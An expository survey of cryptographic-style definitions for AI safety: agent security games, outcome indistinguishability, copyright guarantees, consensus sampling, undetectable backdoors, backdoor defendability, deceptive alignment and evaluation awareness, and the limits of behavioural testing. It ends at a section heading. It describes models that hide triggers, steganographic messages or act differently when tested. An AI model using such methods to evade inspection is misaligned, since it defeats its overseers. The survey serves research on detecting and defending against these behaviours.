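Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, apply this programme to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code and calling other programs. Developers have proposed several systems for restricting what an agent may do. One, Progent, lets a user's requests change the agent's permissions, while another, Conseca, has a second language model write them. It is hard to say which system is safer without a common definition.

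Villa and colleagues model chatbots, classifiers and agents as an *AIOracle* with two phases. LEARN turns data into a model, in one or more rounds. INFER takes the model, a prompt and some context, such as the developer's instructions or an email the agent has fetched, and returns a result. A predicate φ accepts or rejects each combination of prompt, context and result, according to whether the result is correct, useful and harmless. The oracle is *p-complete* if its results satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it.

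Security is then a game:

1. The oracle learns from its data. The attacker may alter the data if the rules allow it.
2. The attacker may inspect the model or send it queries, again if the rules allow it.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if allowed, the context, and the oracle returns a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ rejects the result, unless the win is trivial. For example, an attacker who trained the model to believe that elephants can fly gets no credit for asking whether they can.

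The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus the failure rate that completeness already allows, which is 1 − p. If an oracle is allowed to fail 5% of the time without an attacker, and an attacker can make it fail 8% of the time, the advantage is 0.03.

This framework supports a composition theorem. Suppose φ is the conjunction of two requirements, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. A "creative" oracle proposes a result meant to meet the second, and a "boring" oracle accepts or rejects it according to the first. Villa and colleagues show that if both oracles are complete and secure for their own tasks, their combination is complete and secure for φ. In their terms, Conseca's design implicitly assumes that its policy-writing model is a secure oracle. The boring oracle may have to be about as complex as the creative one.

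They also show that one strict form of confidentiality for training data conflicts with usefulness. In their version of the privacy game, an attacker picks all of the training data except one example, supplies two candidates for that example, and must tell from the model which one the developer used. If the attacker's advantage must be negligible, then by the hybrid argument we could replace every picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, one at a time, without noticeably changing the model. The model therefore cannot have learned to tell cats from dogs. Differential privacy avoids this conflict by allowing a leak that is not negligible.

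The weak point is φ, which Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement. In the chosen-plaintext game, comparing two bits shows whether the adversary won, and many reductions depend on that check. Such reductions are unavailable when φ cannot be computed. In practice someone still has to decide what counts as helpful and harmless, and Villa and colleagues observe that without regulation the developer decides.

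### Six parts of a definition

The definitions so far differ a great deal, but each has to settle six things.

1. The *reference object* is what we compare the real system with, such as an encryption of zeros or an analysis that leaves out one record. In the AIOracle game it is only a number, the failure rate allowed without an attacker.
2. The *observer* is whoever must fail to find a difference. It may be every possible algorithm, every efficient one, or a fixed collection of tests.
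3. *Access* is what the observer may see and do. Black-box access means seeing only outputs, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activations. The number and timing of queries also matter.
4. *Closeness* is how small the difference must be, and whether we measure it by subtracting probabilities or by dividing them.
5. A *usefulness condition* rules out trivial solutions. An AIOracle that always gives unacceptable results is perfectly secure in the game above, since no attacker can make it worse, and only the requirement of completeness excludes it.
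6. *Composition* is what remains of the guarantee after many uses, or when other systems run alongside.

Researchers have already settled most of these for several machine learning problems, and supporters can cite those problems as evidence that the method works outside cryptography.

### Predictions that no test can refute

A hospital's software gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, and nobody can repeat the five years to check the figure. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) therefore ask whether a distinguisher can tell the real outcomes from outcomes generated using the software's probabilities.

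Let p̃(i) be the predicted probability for individual i. To simulate an outcome, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p̃(i). The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a class of distinguishers 𝒜 and a tolerance ε, if every A in 𝒜 satisfies

|Pr[A(i, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(i, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where i is a randomly drawn individual. The reference object is Nature. Nobody can write down the process that determines who survives, but hospitals have records of its outputs, and the definition needs only those.

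Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access with the example of a medical board that audits the software:

- With *no access*, the board sees patients' files and outcomes, real or simulated, but not the predictions.
- With *sample access*, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- With *oracle access*, it can ask for predictions about any patient it likes, including invented ones.
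- With *code access*, it can read the program.

Suppose the software gives half the patients a 90% chance of survival and the other half 10%, but the true chances are the reverse. If none of the board's tests can use the files to tell which half a patient is in, then with no access the board notices nothing, because half the patients survive either way. With sample access, it finds that only 10% of the patients given a 90% chance survived.

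The two lower levels are nearly equivalent to existing notions of fairness. The no-access level corresponds to multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction to be right in each of many subgroups. The sample-access level corresponds to multi-calibration, which requires each predicted value to be right on average within each subgroup. For example, about 70% of the people in a subgroup with a prediction of 70% must have the outcome.

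An algorithm can build a suitable predictor by starting with any predictor and searching 𝒜 for a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε. If it finds one, the distinguisher shows which way to adjust the predictions, so the algorithm makes that adjustment and searches again. Each adjustment brings the predictor closer to Nature's probabilities, so the process stops after roughly 1/ε² rounds.

The predictor's size depends heavily on how much access the tests have to it. If each test is a circuit of size s, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough for the two lower levels of access, however complicated Nature is. With oracle access, a test may query the predictor q times, and each round of adjustment can build q copies of the current predictor into the next one, so the size can reach s·q^(O(1/ε²)). For ε = 0.1 and q = 10, ignoring constants, the factor multiplying s rises from 100 to 10¹⁰⁰.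 The bound for code access is larger still.

Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. A distinguisher with oracle access can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to slightly harder ones. A series of such distinguishers, each quick to run, can force the predictor to solve problems much harder than any of them could solve alone. Dwork and colleagues prove this on the assumption that a standard problem, counting fully connected groups of points in a network, is as hard as it appears. They argue from the gap between the levels that auditors of risk-scoring software should at least have the right to query it. For a similar guarantee about an AI system, letting the distinguisher question the system freely instead of giving it a fixed sample can greatly increase the computation needed to meet the guarantee.

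A predictor can pass every efficient test and still be wrong. Suppose it is already determined which half of the patients will die, but no efficient test can identify them. A predictor that assigns every patient a 50% chance of dying will pass, although each patient's true probability is 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection exposes. The method guarantees only that nobody with the same access and computing power as the tests could have caught the error.

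### A model that never saw the book

For copyright, the developer can build the reference object. In US law, infringement requires both access to the original work and substantial similarity to it, so if two poets independently write the same poem, neither infringes. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compares a generative model with a "safe" model that had no access to the copyrighted work.

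Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x, and let safe_C be a model trained without the work C. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x, every copyrighted work C and every output y that the model can give,

log₂ [p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)] ≤ k.

It follows that for any set E of outputs, p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x). If E is the set of outputs substantially similar to a poem C, and the safe model, which never saw C, produces such an output with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, then a model with k = 10 does so with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁰. The bound also allows copying that the user causes. If the user includes the poem in the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model prints it too.

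Vyas and colleagues also give a method for making such models. They split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. The final model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ assign to it.

Suppose q₁ reproduces a poem from its half of the data 50% of the time, q₂ reproduces a different poem from its own half 50% of the time, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution of harmless outputs. Neither ever reproduces the other's poem. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is therefore zero for each poem, and for a harmless output it is half the output's probability under the shared distribution. These values add up to 1/2, so we double them to make them sum to 1. The combined model never reproduces either poem, and every harmless output is twice as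 likely as under q₁ or q₂, so k = log₂ 2 = 1.

In general, k for a given prompt is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂ on that prompt. This distance is 0 if the two models behave identically and 1 if they have no outputs in common. Unlike differential privacy, the method adds no noise, but it protects less because it covers only the model's outputs, not its weights. A model whose weights contain the whole training set can meet the guarantee if it never outputs the protected parts.

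### Cohen's objection and his replacement

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) uses two constructions to prove that near access-free models can still let users copy training data word for word.

One counterexample uses repeated prompts to show that the guarantee can hold for each answer but fail under composition, when many answers are combined. A model responds to prompt number j with a single bit, which matches bit j of the training data slightly more than half the time, while the safe model tosses a fair coin. With k = 0.1, the definition allows the correct bit to appear with probability 2^0.1 × 0.5, or about 53.6%. A user who repeats each prompt a few thousand times and takes the majority answer can recover the whole training set.

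The other construction needs only one prompt. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so a user may innocently prompt a model with those ideas, for example by asking for rhyming advice about getting on in life. Suppose the training algorithm stores a table that maps each work's ideas to its text. If q₁'s half of the data includes a particular book, q₁ prints that book with certainty when given its ideas. q₂ has no entry for those ideas, so it could print almost anything, including the book with some tiny probability. Only the book has a positive probability under both models, so after rescaling, the combined model prints it with certainty.

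This doesn't contradict any theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because q₁ and q₂ have almost nothing in common on this prompt, so d is close to 1 and the bound on k is very large. But the method still outputs the book, and the user has done nothing wrong. Cohen calls a training algorithm *tainted* if one fixed user who knows only a work's ideas can get the work as output, for every possible dataset. He argues that any meaningful definition should exclude such algorithms.

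His replacement keeps nearly the same reference object but changes the observer. It considers the work a user finally produces, rather than one answer to one prompt, and models the user as an algorithm that can send any number of prompts and draw on anything it already knows. For each copyrighted work c, the "clean room" is a hypothetical setting in which the same user works with a model trained on the same data, minus everything derived from c. The user is *β-blameless* if, for every c, the probability that they produce something substantially similar to c or to any other work missing from the clean room is at most β when they work in that room. A training algorithm is *(κ, β)-clean* if, in the real world, every β-blameless user has at most a κ probability of copying anything.

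Cohen then proves that differential privacy provides this protection if no copyrighted work has left traces in more than one item of the training data. If the data give access to N copyrighted works, an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε·N + 1)β + Nδ.

The theorem requires a very low clean-room risk. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, e^ε·N is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying therefore needs a clean-room risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's illustration gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which is more lenient than his formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a clean-room risk between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the theorem might barely cover the toast but would not cover the novel.

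He calls the result mostly theoretical, partly because of the factor of N. He thinks it is hopeless to clean enough data to train a large model from scratch, although cleaning tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning might be feasible. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

Supporters of the definitional approach can still cite this exchange as evidence for it. Vyas and colleagues stated exactly what they meant by protection, so Cohen could prove their definition too weak, identify which parts had failed, and repair them. Semantic security replaced earlier requirements for encryption in much the same way. An argument about whether a model seemed to respect copyright would have been much harder to settle.

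### Several models, some of them untrustworthy

The method of taking the smaller probability also works against models that misbehave on purpose. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in the paper *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that we have n models, of which at least s are safe, but do not know which ones. Their algorithm needs to draw outputs from each model and to ask how probable each model considers a given output. It does the following up to R times:

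1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Ask all n models for the probability of y, and average the s smallest answers.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to that average divided by the average of all n answers. If it accepts, return y and stop.

If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. Suppose two of three models are safe. When all three give an output the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts the output. A picture with a hidden message might have probability 1 under the model that hid the message and almost 0 under the other two, so the ratio is close to 0.

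The guarantee is that for every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two safe models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of planting a certain vulnerability, then with R = 5 the combination has at most a five-in-a-billion chance, whatever the third model does. Because this holds for every set of outputs, nobody needs to specify which outputs are unsafe. That avoids the problem with φ, but it requires assuming that some of the models are already safe.

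There is also a proof by simulation. The simulation draws R outputs from the safe models alone, and an adversary who knows everything then chooses one of them or abstains. Kalai and colleagues give a rule for this choice that reproduces the algorithm's output distribution exactly. The unsafe models therefore affect the result only through a choice among R + 1 options, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or two bits per prompt when R = 3. The leak adds up across prompts, as it does in differential privacy, so after 34 prompts the bound no longer rules out leaking a 67-bit secret.

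How often the algorithm abstains depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. This limit is 35% for R = 10 and about 0.5% for R = 50, but R = 50 also multiplies the bound on risk by 50. The limit on abstention requires a majority of safe models. Without a majority, the bound on risk still holds, but the unsafe models can cause the algorithm to abstain every time.

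Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on an image model, Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid a 67-bit encoding of an invented credit card number in each of its own. Over 30 prompts the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. The test was easy, as they acknowledge. The hostile source was deterministic, which made its pictures stand out, and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

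Two safe language models developed separately may almost never produce the same page of text, because there are so many ways to write one. Their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, and the algorithm then abstains nearly always. It works better for short, constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. It is also better suited to preventing harms that a safe model would almost never cause. Kalai notes in his talk that if a jailbreak has perhaps a 5% chance of working on today's models, a guarantee that the risk is at most ten times that is not very useful.

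*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a version that chooses among the rejected outputs, rather than abstaining, if all R rounds fail. Its proof assumes that the chance of reaching this last stage is negligible, which is true only when the models overlap substantially. If each round has a 0.1% chance of accepting an output and R = 10, the algorithm reaches the last stage 99% of the time, and the proof gives no useful bound on the risk there. With two safe models out of three, the algorithm takes the two rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios and returns whichever has the higher probability under any single model. When the safe models disagree, this rule can favour the picture with the hidden message.

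## The view that these definitions mainly prove limits

Indistinguishability protects the party with something to hide. In encryption, that party is the honest user, and the distinguisher is an eavesdropper. When people inspect an AI system, the inspector is the distinguisher, and the hidden thing may be a flaw in the model. Suppose no test the inspector may run can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. A test that passes the safe model 99% of the time must then pass the unsafe one almost 99% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. On this view, cryptographic definitions are more useful for proving that inspection can fail than for certifying that a model is safe.

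### Backdoors that no test can find

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, while it behaves normally on nearly all others. The backdoor is *undetectable* if the changed model is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, either to an inspector with black-box access or, in the stronger version, to one with white-box access. The definition also requires that whoever holds the secret can do something nobody else can, because otherwise a change that does nothing would count as an undetectable backdoor.

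Under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden triggers can be undetectable in some kinds of model. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors first argued this, but Aaronson reports technical issues with it in his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one problem with the second condition, which is that someone without the secret can outperform the person who has it when one of the 2022 paper's methods is used. The 2026 paper's own theorem meets both conditions for a restricted class of networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power and all the weights could do little better than guess whether such a network has a hidden trigger.

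Similar limits apply to filters that screen a model's prompts or answers from outside. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

An inspector who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. If someone has tampered with a calculator so that it gets a few chosen sums wrong, a user can still add x and y safely by picking a random number r, asking for (x + r) + (y − r), repeating this with new values of r, and taking the most common answer. Each sum entered looks random, so it is rarely one of the corrupted ones.

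The formal definition of such a defence uses a simulator that never sees the model. For every input and every model that is accurate on average, the defence's output must be statistically close to the simulator's, so whoever planted the backdoor has almost no influence over any single answer. The defence must also require far fewer resources than learning from scratch. Researchers have achieved this when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any comparable structure.

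### Defendability

An inspector who must judge a whole model in advance has a harder task than one who can watch it run and raise an alarm when a trigger arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches the theory of alignment. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some class ℱ, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and define a game:

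1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution 𝒟 over inputs and an original function f from ℱ.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from 𝒟.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from ℱ. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from 𝒟.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random examples of its behaviour.
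5. The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second.

The class ℱ is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with at least that probability. ε measures how much the backdoor changes the function and δ is the defender's chance of failure, so neither symbol means what it does in differential privacy.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The attacker also has to choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, among functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 everywhere else, the attacker could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 on a random input,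 together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

With these rules, a defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

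This works because f and f* rarely disagree. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs avoids every point of disagreement at least 80% of the time, and it then looks exactly like a sample from f. The learner therefore tends to predict f's answer on x*, which differs from f*'s. Voting across many samples corrects for those that include a disagreement. How well the learner predicts depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. With enough votes, the defender's probability of winning is at least roughly 1 − 15dε, which is 99.85% when d = 100 and ε = one in a million.

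The defence fails once ε reaches about 1/d. The attacker can use d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible, pick a combination at random, and flip only the answer on the trigger. The result is also a random combination, so the defender can't distinguish it from the original. With unlimited computing power, a class is therefore defendable with confidence approaching 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

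The learner in that proof takes exponential time. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a good approximation of any function in it from random examples. Christiano and colleagues use the same voting method to show that every such class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, and their first counterexample is a collection of random functions. Nobody can learn these functions, but they differ so much from one another that the attacker can't find a suitable f*.

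Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after k tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender counts the tests applied to an input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If the trigger passes through j questions in f and k in f*, then the trees disagree on every input that answers all those questions the same way, and these are at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs. So j + k must be at least 40, and one of the two paths must have at least 20 questions. A random input reaches depth 20 in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. The long path is therefore almost always in f*, and a defender who rejects every input that reaches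 depth 20 will rarely be wrong.

General programs, represented as Boolean circuits of polynomial size, are at the other extreme. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that these circuits are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even though it has the circuit's full description and the actual trigger.

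The Alignment Project's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable as a central challenge. Finding one would prove that defenders can succeed even where efficient learning is impossible. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

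### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they resemble *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates when its inputs suggest that it is in training and stops cooperating when they don't. In the analogy, 𝒟 is the training data, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The training process takes the role of the attacker. ARC argues in its summary that ε would be small in practice, because training would correct a deceptive model that often disagreed with the cooperative one. By the theorem, detection would then be possible in principle.

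But the defence relies on a random trigger, which a small sample will probably miss. A deceptive model's triggers would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The defender also has to train new models on the old one's behaviour, using a learning process similar to the one that produced the deception. ARC worries that many other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one would favour deceptive models.

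The decision-tree defence avoids this weakness because it examines how the function reached its answer and never runs it on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic*. If a model has some internal process for concluding that training is over, that process should be active on triggers and inactive on most random inputs, so a defender might spot it. Few mechanistic defences exist so far, and looking for unusual activity is not always enough. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight.

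Developers also know more than the defender in the game, because they can record the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew the secret used to build the backdoor could easily find the trigger. Developers might similarly use training records to detect a deceptive model, even if nobody can interpret its weights.

### What passing a test shows

Much safety testing looks only at behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such testing identifies only a class of policies, where a policy is a rule for how the model responds in every situation. The response may depend on the conversation so far and on a cue correlated with being tested, such as a stock phrase in the instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls this dependence *evaluation awareness*, and it need not involve any intention to deceive. The theorem makes three assumptions:

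- The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The possible policies include some that depend on the cue.
- Two of the possible policies agree in every tested situation but differ somewhere else.

No test of this kind can tell those two policies apart. The probability of a test transcript depends on the tester's moves and the model's responses. The two policies respond identically to every move and cue that can occur in the test, so each transcript is equally likely under both. A distinguisher's advantage is therefore exactly zero, however much computing power it has.

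The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. That assumption is hard to deny for a large language model, but it brings the theorem close to the familiar point that finite tests cannot cover every case. The cue makes the problem worse in practice, because a policy that responds to it can misbehave on ordinary requests, and more tests containing the same cue will not expose the misbehavior.

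A corollary gives testers a target, which is to keep low the information a model has about whether it is being tested. Suppose the model is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and let I be the information, in nats, that all its observations together carry about which it is in (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats). The total variation distance between its behaviour in tests and in use is then at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1, however deceptive the model is. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound is uninformative, because the distance can never exceed 1. I includes clues in users' requests as well as in the test's formatting.

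Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to switch policies. Whatever the user asked, the model was trained to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It did this 100% of the time on new user prompts. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have concluded that the model always refuses.

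When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in two thirds of them. In the 1,440 cases meant to signal deployment, it answered "comply" once and "refuse" 501 times. The switch depended heavily on the exact wording. The experiment shows that standard fine-tuning can produce such a policy when someone trains for it, which is all that Santos-Grueiro claims. Because the task had only two valid labels, the experiment is weak evidence about how a model would hide real misconduct, or whether one would do so without such training. Experiments on sandbagging address these questions more directly.

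### How wrong a risk estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies what testers can miss. In one example, a company tests a self-driving car where snow is rare, and a customer then drives it in snow almost every day. Snow is the trigger, and nobody is hiding anything. Srivastava uses ε for the share of test cases that contain a trigger, δ for the share in actual use, and L for the gap between the model's expected loss on inputs with a trigger and on other inputs, where losses run from 0 to 1.

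Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on triggers. The tester draws m test cases at random, watches the outputs, and estimates the expected loss in use. The bound on the error follows in five steps:

1. In a single test case, the two models can behave differently only if the case contains a trigger. The total variation distance between their outputs is therefore at most ε.
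2. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m cases contains a trigger, and both models then produce the same results. If T is the total variation distance between the models' results over the whole test, 1 − T is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. In use, the two models' expected losses differ by at least δL.
4. Toss a coin to decide which model to test. If the tester's estimate is closer to the other model's expected loss, it is wrong by at least δL/2.
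5. Even the best method of telling the models apart picks the wrong one with probability (1 − T)/2, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2.

Multiplying the error in step 4 by the probability in step 5 gives

expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two models, so the error for at least one of them must be this large.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test case in 10,000 but in half the cases in use, and the model fails only on triggers and always fails on them. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. After 1,000 tests, the chance of having seen no trigger, (1 − ε)ᵐ, is still about 0.905, so the expected error in the estimated risk is at least about 0.11. This bound can be tightened. If no trigger has appeared, the results fit both this model and one that never fails, so the true risk could be 0.5 or 0. Any estimate in between is wrong by 0.25 on average across the two, which raises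 the minimum expected error to about 0.23. The tester needs ln(20)/ε, or about 30,000 cases, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

Srivastava proves that even a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers has an expected error of at least (εL/4)(1 − mε) on some models. In the example, that is only about 0.00002. The triggers in the proof are spread so evenly that no choice of questions finds them faster, but they are then as rare in use as in testing and do little harm. To make triggers common in use but impossible for an adaptive tester to find, Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption and a deployment environment that holds a secret.

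White-box access could help through a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal activations and flags inputs that seem to set off the hidden behaviour. Let α₁ be the share of triggers the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs it leaves alone. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for a probe that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. If γ is positive, as Srivastava assumes, the tester can correct for the probe's mistakes when estimating the share of inputs that are triggers. For example, if α₀ is 95% and α₁ is 85%, γ is 0.8. If the probe flags 20% of inputs, the estimated share of triggers is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.8, or about 19%.

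Srivastava's theorem states that to estimate the risk to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

18/(γ²r²) · ln(12/η)

cases from actual use, and the same number from testing. With γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each. A poor probe with γ = 0.1 needs about 4 million.

The assumptions bring back much of the difficulty that a sample size independent of ε seems to remove. The correction requires α₁, which the tester can measure only with known triggers. The tester also needs cases from actual use, and anyone who can score the model's behaviour on those cases doesn't need a probe, because averaging about 740 losses gives the same accuracy. A probe is most useful when people can collect realistic inputs but cannot easily judge the outcomes. The proof also treats the average loss on flagged inputs as if every test case contributed to it. When triggers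 are rare in testing, few cases do, so the stated sample size is too small.

### From existence proofs to trained models

The results on undetectable backdoors, external filters and circuits all have the same form: there is a model for which every efficient inspector fails. They rule out a method that works for every possible model, but they don't establish how often training produces a model that defeats inspection. Srivastava notes that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models hide their behaviour in this way. Unlike these results, the passive bound needs no adversary, and it applies to the car in the snow. But a tester must know how common the triggers are to use it.

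Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before. They cite a 2016 case in which someone used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That precedent is a good reason to worry about a malicious developer, who can deliberately look for the worst case. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because ordinary training doesn't search for the worst case.

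It is partly a mathematical question whether ordinary networks have properties that efficient inspectors can't find, even when nobody has hidden them. The Alignment Project notes that one of the 2022 results needs a network with special algebraic structure, and asks whether a more general method exists. Bogdanov and colleagues prove their result for less artificial networks. Their theorem also implies that for every network in their class, backdoored or not, there are pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical and that no efficient algorithm can find.

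Paul Christiano has proposed a conjecture that, if true, would weaken this view. Suppose a network's outputs are lists of numbers, and a list with no positive entry represents a disaster. A random network will produce such a list for some input. Christiano conjectures that if a particular network never does, there is a short explanation that an efficient checker could use to tell it from a random network with, say, 99% confidence. If the conjecture holds, there is always evidence that an inspector could check when a network is safe in this sense, though that evidence might be hard to find. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason will usually be inscrutable.

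The evidence is firmer for triggers installed through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. If training on those labels succeeds, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn to recognise the trigger too. So if a trigger condition is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for an easy condition, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

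Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the existence proofs, because the attackers in those proofs can shape the model in other ways. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and it concerns identifying the trigger rather than detecting that one exists. With deceptive alignment, nobody has labelled any triggers, so an inspector would first have to catch the model misbehaving.

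## The view that alignment is the wrong kind of property

Proving that a model is aligned requires a definition of alignment. Cryptographers can usually write down their ideal in a line. Critics of the indistinguishability approach doubt that anyone can write down such an ideal for alignment. If they are right, the approach fails before any proof begins.

Aaronson ran into this difficulty at OpenAI. The alignment team there hoped that theorems about interactive proofs could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier could force a powerful AI to tell the truth, but those theorems apply only to statements already in mathematical form. He asks how anyone would formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that this is about 90% of the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, Goldwasser says she doesn't know what alignment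 with human values means, since those values seem to keep changing.

Aaronson and Goldwasser doubt that anyone has defined alignment, but they think theory can help make AI safe, and both still work on it. Aaronson leads a group at the University of Texas at Austin that looks for narrower problems, such as how to define a hidden shutdown command that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities. Goldwasser describes cryptography as the field responsible for letting people trust powerful technology.

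### Why not use the ideal itself?

If a developer had a reference model that was known to be aligned and was as capable and cheap as the real model, the developer could release the reference model instead. If no such reference model exists, it is unclear what the real model should be compared with.

Cryptographers avoid this dilemma because they use their ideals only for comparison. An encryption of zeros carries no message, and the incorruptible referee of secure computation doesn't exist. An ideal for alignment could likewise be well defined but impractical. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of ARC asks for a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, and accepts that the function may be too slow to use.

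But someone must be able to sample from the ideal or prove theorems about it. For example, the ideal could be a panel of wise people who deliberate for a month over each answer. We can describe the panel in a sentence, but we can't prove much about what it would decide, and it can't judge many answers. If it examines 300 of the model's answers and rejects none, the model's failure rate could still be 1%. So the objection rules out an ideal that is as good as the real system and as easy to run. It doesn't rule out an ideal that is harder to run, but that ideal may support only a weak comparison.

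### A flawed reference
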